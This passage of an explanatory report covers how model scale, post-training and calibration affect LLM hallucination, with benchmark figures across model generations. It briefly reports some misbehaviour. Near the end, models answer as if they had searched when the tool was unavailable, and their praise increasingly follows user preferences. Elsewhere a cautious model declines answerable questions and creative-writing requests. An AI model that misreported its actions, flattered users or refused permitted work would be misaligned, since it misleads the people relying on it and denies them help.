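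Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested this on 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. The models received 270 coding requests that nobody can satisfy, across six programming languages. Some were impossible in theory, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others involved packages, commands or protocols that sound real but do not exist. A third group mostly had a visible flaw, such as a misspelled package name. A judge model marked whether each reply contained made-up code, and its labels matched human labels 94% of the time.

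| Share of replies with made-up code | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14–32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that are impossible in theory | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Things that sound real but do not exist | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Invented JavaScript (npm) and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Misspellings and similar requests | 34% | 10% | 13% |

The third row covers a subset of the requests in the second. On this subset, the models above 80 billion parameters did only a little better than the smallest. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, made up code for all 22 requests. When Dasu and colleagues asked it how to use an invented package called dotenv-vault-lite, it gave installation commands, options and a security tip. Of the 17 models, 16 answered this request as if the package existed.

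Larger models may do better on theoretical impossibilities because textbooks and websites explain them repeatedly. But nobody writes that a particular package does not exist, so a model that has never seen a name can't easily distinguish a nonexistent package from an obscure one. The models caught misspelled names 86% of the time, probably because the real names are familiar. When the package was invented rather than misspelled, JavaScript requests led to made-up code 94% of the time.

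The small models were mostly older, and Dasu and colleagues ran the models up to 32 billion parameters at reduced numerical precision, so the table does not separate the effect of size from the effects of age and precision. The only comparison that nearly isolates size is between OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and 120B, which share a family and a training recipe. Both made up code on 46% of the requests. The larger model did so slightly less often for theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%), but not for things that do not exist (80% against 79%). This suggests that much of the improvement in the table's first row comes from something other than size.

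*KGHaluBench* tested the same two models on real subjects, and the larger one made fewer errors. Among attempted replies, errors about the subject fell from 49.6% for the smaller model to 22.7% for the larger, and errors of detail fell from 52.3% to 42.4%. The larger model also declined less often, so greater caution does not explain the improvement. A larger model knows more about real subjects, but this does not seem to make it better at recognizing ones that don't exist.

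One large model, MiniMax-M3 (428 billion parameters), made up code for only 31% of the things that do not exist, about half the rate of the large models as a group. It reasons at length before replying, and on 28 of 361 prompts it used its whole reasoning allowance without giving an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 is larger and did far worse, so the difference probably comes from training and long reasoning rather than size.

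The requests were invented and worded from templates, so these rates do not show how often programmers run into the problem. Wording alone changed the rate by 21 points. Models made up code most often when the request sounded like routine work, such as an example for internal documentation, and least often when it sounded like a learner's question.

### The training data

Developers usually give larger models more training text, so a comparison between sizes can mix the effects of parameters and data. Models of nearly the same size can also differ widely. In *KGHaluBench*, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters described the wrong subject in 55.0% of attempted replies, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion did so in 27.1%. Both models rarely declined to answer. The gap is as large as the one between the two gpt-oss models, which differ sixfold in size. The data, the post-training or both could have caused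 it, but the two developers published no shared recipe or controlled comparison that would show which.

More text does not help much if it repeats what a model already knows or if the model has too few parameters to store it. Li found that models of the same size did not learn a larger number of obscure facts between 2023 and 2026, although developers changed their training text in that time. This is consistent with parameters being the bottleneck but does not prove it, because the newer text may not have contained more about those facts.

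The evidence for an effect of repetition is better. Miao and Kearns showed the effect in small models, through the singleton rate, and Li's figures on real models suggest the same effect. Across the 78 subjects with page-view data, English Wikipedia views correlated strongly with how many models got the fact right (0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match). People probably write more about subjects with more views.

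Whether a model gets a fact right depends on how often that particular fact appears in the training data, and the subject's fame helps only indirectly. Li grouped institutions and places by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. For the most prominent group, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. A well-known bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them mention the year it opened. Models did better on the founding years of academic journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and worse on the founding years of towns. Models also guess more on questions about years, because any four-digit number sounds plausible. Wrong answers made up 37% to 47% of replies to these questions, compared with less than 1% for questions about capitals.

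These correlations can't establish causation, and Li did not count mentions in any training text. Citations and similar measures of prominence explained only about a third of the variation in models' knowledge of computer scientists. That knowledge was much greater for a researcher with a widely used tool than for others with as many citations, probably because tutorials and documentation repeat the name.

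Developers can filter out text they consider bad before training a model. If Lin and colleagues are right about imitative falsehoods, removing pages that spread myths should reduce these falsehoods. But careless filtering would also remove pages that correct the myths, as well as little-known pages that contain rare facts. The models in these comparisons differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of filtering.

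Synthetic text, which a model writes and a developer then uses for training, can repeat a fact more often. This should help a model learn the fact, but synthetic text can't contain facts that the writing model didn't know, and it can pass on errors. Li measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to hard questions that both got wrong. The rate was typically zero for models from different developers, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched the wrong answers of GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral and Qwen-Max between 36% and 50% of the time. Li thinks Baidu probably trained ERNIE on text written by several of these models. Other explanations are possible, and no outsider can check Baidu's training data.

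A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubted that developers would find it worthwhile to pretrain on very rare facts when synthetic data and reinforcement learning bring larger gains. If the commenter is right, future models could grow without learning many more obscure facts, which would weaken the link that Li measured.

### Which errors scale removes

Scale most reduces errors about things that the training text describes often enough for a larger model to learn, such as who a moderately well-known person is. These errors fell by about three quarters between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models. Errors about specific details fall more slowly, because each detail has to appear often enough on its own. A larger model also learns more of the very obscure facts, but some remain beyond it, and each further gain takes several times as many parameters.

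The evidence that scale reduces false answers is weakest for made-up names that sound real. The misconceptions in *TruthfulQA* are a different problem because the training text itself contains them. Early models answered those questions less truthfully as they grew, and later systems improved mostly for reasons other than size.

Scale also has little effect on whether a model guesses or declines to answer when it lacks the answer. GPT-4.1 almost always guessed and the smallest GPT-5 models almost never did, so the chance of a false answer to such a question depends mainly on how the developer trained the model after pretraining.

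## What does training after pretraining do to false answers?

Developers usually post-train a model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to write the kind of answer that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer when comparing two. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Any of these stages can change how a model responds to a question it can't answer. The cleanest evidence of a stage's effect comes from testing the same model before and after it.

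Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) sorted the answers of models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families into correct, avoidant and incorrect. As developers made the models larger and trained them to follow instructions, confident errors replaced avoidant answers. This would be expected if developers choose models by tests that give no credit for declining to answer. Not all newer models follow this pattern.

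### One model at three stages

The Allen Institute for AI published versions of its open OLMo 3 models from after each stage of post-training. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked three of the 7-billion-parameter versions to write biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. Judge models split each biography into single claims and checked them against the person's page. The number of unsupported claims below is calculated from the other figures.

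| Last stage completed | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 30.7% |
| Preference training | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 51.8% |

Unsupported claims fell by more than half, mostly during preference training, when the model began declining to write some biographies. It wrote 220 fewer biographies at the end of training than after fine-tuning but made slightly more supported claims in total, probably because it mostly declined to write biographies of the people it had learned least about.

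So post-training can replace confident errors with avoidance, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found. Claude models and the smallest GPT-5 models, which seldom guess on obscure questions, are further evidence of this. But OLMo 3 did not learn to decline in general. Becker and colleagues also asked it about 500 people, places and products, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. On these it declined 7 times after fine-tuning and 29 times at the end of training, and it made about 2,000 unsupported claims at both points.

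### Example answers that contain new facts

Supervised fine-tuning can cause false answers. Suppose a base model has never learned where a minor painter was born, and a fine-tuning example gives her birthplace as Ghent. The developer wants to teach the model how to write a short biography, but the model may instead learn to supply a birthplace whether or not it has learned the correct one.

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on closed-book questions, varying the share whose answers it did not already know. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), the model hallucinated more as that share rose. According to the same paper, Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples it saw in training, so it answers confidently if those examples all contain confident answers.

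Later work found a second cause of false answers, which is that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model forget facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model learned the question format within one or two passes through the fine-tuning data and reached 93% accuracy on facts it already knew that were not in that data. As it began to learn the new facts, its accuracy on the old ones fell by about 15 points. When the researchers left the new facts out, accuracy stayed stable.

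Becker and colleagues looked for the effect in ordinary training data, a set of 3,468 conversations written by volunteers. They asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, five questions about each factual claim in the example answers and sampled two answers to each question. They counted a claim as known if at least two of the questions got an answer that agreed with it and no more than two got one that contradicted it. By this standard, about a fifth of the claims were unknown to the base model. They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, with the same 1,777 normal answers and 302 refusals, and changed only which factual claims the answers kept.

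| Claims kept that the base model knew | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 51.8% |
| Half | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 39.5% |
| None | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 39.1% |

All three versions were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to use them. A model can apparently learn when to decline only if the answers it imitates stay within what it knows. Half a share of unknown claims did about as much damage as a full share, which does not match the steady rise that Gekhman and colleagues reported. However, this was one small model and one small dataset, and the answers also differed in length.

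Training on more example data did not increase the share of supported claims. The same base model wrote biographies with 34.4% of claims supported after training on Tülu 3, a much larger public collection, compared with 36.0% after training on the small set of conversations.

### Calibration after preference training

A model needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right in order to decline to answer at the right moments. Base models' estimates are fairly good, but OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4, described earlier, showed that its estimates got worse in post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six open models using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

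They measured the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts a model's predictions into ten bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its band. If a model is on average 90% confident in the answers in a band and 70% of them are right, the gap is 20 points.

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | Calibration error, base → post-trained |
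|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6 → 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7% → 73.0% | 4.3 → 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5% → 58.1% | 6.2 → 42.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3 → 24.5 |

After this training, every model was more accurate but worse calibrated. In each family, the larger model's calibration worsened at most about half as much as the smaller one's. The training itself added 13.1 points of calibration error on average, and formatting the question as a chat, as users see it, added another 2.7.

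These comparisons cover post-training as a whole. To find the stage responsible, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after preference training as well. They asked each question 50 times, grouped the replies by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence, so if 35 of 50 replies name Paris, the confidence is 70%. The preference-trained version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

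Their explanation is based on what each stage penalises. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, which a model can reduce by becoming better calibrated. Preference training lacks this penalty and favours whichever answer the judge picked. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and colleagues that the reward models used in this training tend to give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

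Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between how capable a base model was and how well calibrated it was. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, so the calibration that a larger assistant lacks was mostly present in its base model.

Post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as the model's previous reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for the model's own reply, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer into the user's message improved calibration without retraining, so a user who replies "are you sure?" is asking in the setup where the model's confidence is less reliable.

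A poorly calibrated model is worse at selecting which answers to withhold, but it does not necessarily give more false answers, as the accuracy column shows.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Models now learn to reason largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning and then an answer, and a program checks the answer. This suits mathematics, where a model can try a wrong approach, abandon it and still reach the right result.

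Rewarding a model for correct answers to factual questions can also teach it falsehoods. Suppose a model is asked for the world's highest mountain. In its reasoning, it writes that Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself, and answers "Everest". The answer earns the reward, and training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement. The researchers collected false statements from attempts that had reached the right answer, made each one an option in a multiple-choice question, and tested the models on these questions throughout training. The models picked a false statement 4.8 percentage points more often after it had appeared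 in a rewarded attempt. The increase was 0.2 points for false statements from questions outside the training set.

Models memorised the falsehoods they had corrected as strongly as those they had left uncorrected. Memorisation was stronger for harder questions, probably because the training method gives a correct attempt more weight when few other attempts succeed. A second pass through the training data did not undo it. When one of the options was "None of the above", the models chose it 7.2 percentage points less often after training had rewarded the falsehood. The largest drop, from 41.6% to 24.0%, was in Qwen3-30B on questions about stories and articles.

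Atmakuru and Goyal note that a five-point rise on a multiple-choice question does not mean that the model will state the falsehood to a user unprompted. However, they also found that the models became more likely to write the false statement when given the original question. The mechanism could have contributed to the higher hallucination rates of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but the experiment did not include those models.

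According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the last stage of OLMo 3's training used reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts with checkable rewards. After this stage, the model declined slightly more requests for biographies and made fewer unsupported claims. What reinforcement learning rewards therefore seems to matter more for false answers than the method itself.

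### Rewards for declining

A penalty of L points for wrong answers makes answering pay only above a confidence of L/(1 + L), as explained earlier. A developer can raise that threshold by also giving an abstention a reward, a. The model should then answer only if its probability c of being right satisfies

c > (a + L) / (1 + L)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns nothing and abstaining earns half a point, a model maximises its expected reward by answering only when it is more than 50% confident. If abstaining earns as much as a right answer, that threshold rises to 100%, and a model trained only to maximise the reward would decline everything. A developer who uses such a reward needs another way to keep the model answering, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

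The Qwen3-8B experiment described earlier, from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used that reward, yet the model still answered almost half of the questions. Based on the published figures, the share of all questions it got right fell by at most about 4 percentage points.

Thresholds like these work only if c is accurate. With a 75% threshold, an assistant that is 90% sure but right 65% of the time will answer when it should abstain. Some researchers reward the confidence estimate directly. In *CALIBER* (2026), the model states its confidence once before reasoning and once after. The reward compares the first estimate with results across a group of attempts and the second with the result of that attempt. After 500 training steps, the method gave the best trade-off among those compared for a model with 7 billion parameters, and it was among the best calibrated for one with 30 billion. *Post-Training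 Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that needs no human labels and bases the reward on how clearly the model prefers its chosen words over the alternatives. It improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without lowering accuracy. Neither experiment shows whether these improvements extend to open questions from ordinary users.

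Training a model to be more cautious can make it less helpful. Becker and colleagues' main version, trained on answers with the unknown claims removed, declined 66% of questions about invented concepts, up from 44% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also declined 79% of the unanswerable questions in another set, where a noun had been swapped for a made-up one, up from 51%. But 37% of the questions it declined in that set had answers. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing. In biographies, it made about half as many supported claims as the ordinary version.

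### Facts that models hold but do not use

A model can also answer wrongly when the fact is stored in its parameters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it could use the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the direction in which Wikipedia states the fact and two in reverse. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first gig and, in reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

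GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. Nearly all of these failures were wrong answers, because the prompts asked for short answers and the models rarely declined to answer.

Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as usable only if it succeeded on all four questions. Still, Gemini 3 Pro had stored most of the rare facts but recalled them less reliably than common ones. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed.

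This qualifies Li's finding that larger models do better on obscure facts because they can store more of them. Both findings can be true, because anything with a Wikipedia page is well known compared with the subjects of Li's hardest questions, some of whom are researchers with only 10 to 50 citations. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while failures to recall stored facts became more common.

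Reasoning helps models most with recalling facts they already store. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those that were not stored. So although training after pretraining can introduce false statements, it also helps models recall true ones.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied a different way that models fail to use a fact. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit two similar scientists, each followed by one detail that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose the right scientist. Separately, they asked the models two questions about the deciding detail, one for each scientist. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning chose wrongly 37% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning 24%, and GPT-5.2 about 11%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest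 error rate, about 3%, but Gemini had helped to write the questions.

Many of these errors came from models that had correctly answered a separate question about each fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning still chose the wrong scientist 19% of the time when it had answered both questions correctly. Such errors accounted for between 36% and 80% of all errors, depending on the model and setting. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors. More reasoning cut Claude's overall error rate from 24% to 6% but hardly changed GPT-5.2's.

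The same thing happens with everyday advice. When a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 questions with this kind of conflict, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers designed the questions to mislead, so these rates are far higher than users would see.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to frequent associations in the training text, such as between short distances and walking. They could not inspect that text, and their results contradicted one simple version of this explanation, because models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

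Training a model to decline when it is uncertain will probably do little for such errors, because the model often shows no sign of uncertainty. Hu and colleagues tested three common uncertainty detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the scientist questions. Given one right and one wrong answer, the detectors identified the wrong one 53% to 58% of the time (chance is 50%). A detector that could compare the answer with both scientists' full profiles did so 99% of the time.

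## Have false answers become rarer from one model generation to the next?

In most comparisons that developers publish, the newer model gives fewer false answers than the one it replaces, but the decline has not been steady. In April 2025, OpenAI's new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini gave false answers about people two to three times as often as the older o1. Later that year, GPT-5.1 made slightly more errors than GPT-5.

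### What developers report about their own models

Developers often change their tests between releases, so each row of the table compares models on a single test, using figures the developer published together. The arrows run from the older model to the newer one.

| Test | Denominator | Date | Models | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | all questions | April 2025 | o1 → o3 | 16% → 33% |
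| PersonQA | all questions | April 2025 | o1 → o4-mini | 16% → 48% |
| SimpleQA, no web search | all questions | August 2025 | o3 → gpt-5-thinking | 46% → 40% |
| SimpleQA, no web search | all questions | September 2025 | o4-mini → gpt-5-thinking-mini | 75% → 26% |
| Prompts typical of production traffic, with web search | claims | August 2025 | GPT-4o → GPT-5, quick version | 12.9% → 9.6% |
| Prompts typical of production traffic, with web search | claims | August 2025 | o3 → gpt-5-thinking | 12.7% → 4.5% |
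| Prompts modelled on ChatGPT conversations | claims | December 2025 | GPT-5 → 5.1 → 5.2, all Thinking | 1.1% → 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Prompts modelled on ChatGPT conversations | responses (major errors only) | December 2025 | GPT-5 → 5.1 → 5.2, all Thinking | 7.3% → 8.8% → 5.8% |
| High-stakes medical, legal and financial prompts | claims | 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant → GPT-5.5 Instant | 52.5% fewer |
| Conversations that users flagged for errors | responses | September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | "substantially fewer" |
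| Questions with false premises | all questions | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Mythos Preview | 24% → 20% |
| SimpleQA Verified | all questions (wrong or declined) | November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 45.5% → 27.9% |

PersonQA is OpenAI's own set of questions on public facts about people. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI also reported the share of questions each model answered correctly, which was 47% for o1, 59% for o3 and 36% for o4-mini. Right and wrong answers add up to 63% for o1 and 92% for o3, so o1 presumably declined 37% of the questions and o3 declined 8%. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones.

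This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more true ones and more false ones. OpenAI added that it needed more research to understand the cause. The smaller o4-mini did worse because it attempted more questions than o1 but got fewer right.

GPT-5 brought the rates down again in August 2025. According to CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), the quick version, which answers without long reasoning, had a 26% lower share of wrong claims than GPT-4o, and 44% fewer of its responses contained a major error. The reasoning version improved much more, but OpenAI compared it with o3 and not with o1, so the comparison does not show whether GPT-5 was better than the model that came before the April reversal.

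The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, as reported by the website Aigazine. Aigazine put the improvement at roughly 30 to 40%, which is about right compared with GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 Thinking had only about a fifth fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5 Thinking.

The two cards also give different error rates for GPT-5 itself. In August, OpenAI found mistakes in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and major errors in 4.8% of its responses. The December figures for GPT-5 Thinking are 1.1% and 7.3%. One rate fell to a quarter and the other rose by half, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the counting or the model. Comparing GPT-5's August claim rate with GPT-5.2's December rate gives an 82% improvement, while comparing the December rates for both models gives 27%.

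Much of what OpenAI reports for 2026 compares one model with another. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, the company said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on conversations that users had flagged, a smaller reduction than on the high-stakes prompts. On a similar set, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. The gains were largest when the models had little time to reason.

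Elbadil's *جدل GPT-6 Astra*, an article in Arabic, gives hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor but doesn't name the test. It also reports that OpenAI briefly changed the published 4.2% to 2.0% before changing it back. These numbers are best treated as unconfirmed. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, so even a comparison within one system card may not reflect the models users had at launch.

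No single test has been run on every model from o1 to Astra. Each successive drop in the rate of false answers was measured on different prompts, so multiplying the drops together would give a meaningless total.

Anthropic's published figures show a smaller change. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a model rejects a question's false premise. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures can't be compared with those in its earlier cards.

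The company also tested Mythos Preview, its newest model in the comparison, in 12 languages on questions from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. The model got 12.1% wrong, the lowest share among the models compared, and said it was unsure on 55.2%, so it got about a third right. It kept its errors low on these obscure facts mainly by abstaining.

According to Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model answered 72.1% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a large gain in knowledge, but the figures do not separate wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer.

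### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis runs the same closed-book test on every developer's models. Jackson and colleagues drew its questions from 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The main score, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls the net score, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one, and gives nothing for a partly correct answer or an abstention. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0.

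When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 53% of the questions correctly, 14 percentage points more than the previous best model. Its net score of 13 implies that it got about 40% wrong and declined or partly answered only about 7%.

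By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis had removed saturated questions, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a published guessing share of 11% and a net score of 54, which together imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Accuracy rose by about six points between Gemini 3 Pro and Carbon, while wrong answers fell from about 40% to about 5%. The harder question set hides some of the gain in knowledge, but most of the drop in wrong answers must still come from Carbon declining or only partly answering questions, which it does more than a third of the time.

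Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, 68%, but judging by its net score, it gets about 22% of the questions wrong, nearly five times as many as Carbon. Carbon would be safer for somebody who can't check the answers, though Fable might be preferable for somebody who checks every one.

A low guessing share can also mean that a model hardly answers at all. A mid-2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B as the best model on this measure, with 1%. The "1B" stands for a billion parameters, far too few to store many of these facts, so the model presumably declined almost everything. Large models have come closer to that figure while still answering many questions. In the spring of 2026, the lowest guessing share on the leaderboard was 17%, for Grok 4.20, and in the autumn Gemini 4 Argon reached 4%. Argon also declines many questions, and its net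 score of no more than 46 means that it gets fewer than half of them right.

Developers could have raised their models' scores by training on the published questions. To check this, Artificial Analysis compared scores on the public questions with scores on others that it keeps private. Across 86 models, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the models ranked almost identically on both sets. Memorising the public questions therefore does not seem to explain the gains.

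### Fifty old findings, tested again

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published on 2 November 2026, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou re-tested 50 widely cited findings about language models, from sycophancy to weaknesses in handling long documents. For each finding, they ran the same setup on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026, including small and large models, both open-weight and closed.

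They measured how much of the original effect was left as a relative effect size, where 1 means that the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means that it has gone. They then fitted a trend line through the models, ordered by release date, and classified the claim as expired if the line's value on 30 September 2026 was 0.2 or less.

By this definition, a claim can expire while the effect it describes still occurs. Suppose a paper found that a model invents half of its references. If the effect is measured as that rate, the claim expires once the trend line falls to 10%, which is still one invented reference in ten. Queen and Zou state that an effect can also remain strong in individual models after the claim has expired.

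Of the 50 claims, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) had persisted and 3 (6%) had strengthened. The expired findings lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in *Nature*. The tendency to overcomplicate simple mathematical problems disappeared fastest, after about six weeks, while the tendency to describe Black women as resilient disproportionately often lasted more than three years.

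Most of the claims that no longer hold describe things older models could not do, such as counting letters, doing arithmetic in bases other than ten, finding a fact in the middle of a long document or giving real references. Claims about invented package names and hallucinations in niche subjects still hold in a weaker form, roughly as the statistical theory predicts.

In a 2023 paper, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews, and looked up every work it cited. ChatGPT had invented 55% of them. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invent references, although some models still do. Stephen Turner, a scientist who writes about the field, sums up their chart in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026) as showing rates at or near zero for the best current models.

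*Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, 2024) tested whether three models could find the studies used in 11 published medical reviews. A reference counted as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-3.5 hallucinated 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%. GPT-3.5 gave only 139 references and GPT-4 only 119, so chance could explain the gap between them, and the test does not establish that GPT-4 was an improvement.

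Invented references have nearly disappeared, but this is weak evidence about error rates on facts that appear only once in the training text, because the statistical theory predicts a minimum error rate for those facts but not for references.

Queen and Zou's figures have several weaknesses. A trend line through 20 models of very different sizes can hide large differences between them, and where a claim is near the one-fifth threshold, a few models can change the verdict. The prompts come from well-known papers, so developers may have trained on them or on discussion of them, most likely for famous failures such as counting the letters in "strawberry". Published effects tend to be somewhat inflated because striking results attract more citations, so a careful repeat would often find a smaller effect even if the models had not changed. Queen and Zou published the work as a web page, and no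 journal had reviewed it when *Nature* reported on it.

The choice of claims also affects the results, because a study that starts from the failures of older models can show that those failures have faded but will miss most failures that only newer models have. Even so, three of the claimed failures grew stronger. Models now favour their own writing more when judging, their praise follows the user's preferences more closely, and the random numbers they produce are less random.

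### Why the trends disagree

A model's measured rate of false answers also depends on the test. Since 2023, Vectara, which sells document-search software, has run a leaderboard on which models summarise a text and a checking program looks for statements that the text does not support. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers it alongside AA-Omniscience as a measure of factuality. On the original set of mostly short texts, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 1.4%, and a few models were below 1%. In November 2025, Vectara switched to more than 7,700 longer articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On the new set, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all had rates above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro's new figure is several times higher than GPT-4's old one, but most of the difference comes from the longer texts.

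Changes in how often models abstain also matter. Accuracy rose both from o1 to o3 and from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, but wrong answers doubled in the first case and fell sharply in the second.

Web search also changes what a test measures, from what the model remembers to how well it uses what it finds. On HalluHard, a test of multi-turn conversations, search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from about 60% to about 30%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. A model that relies on search can also mislead its user in a new way, by answering as if it had searched when it could not. When OpenAI gave models tasks that needed a search tool and made the tool unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra did.

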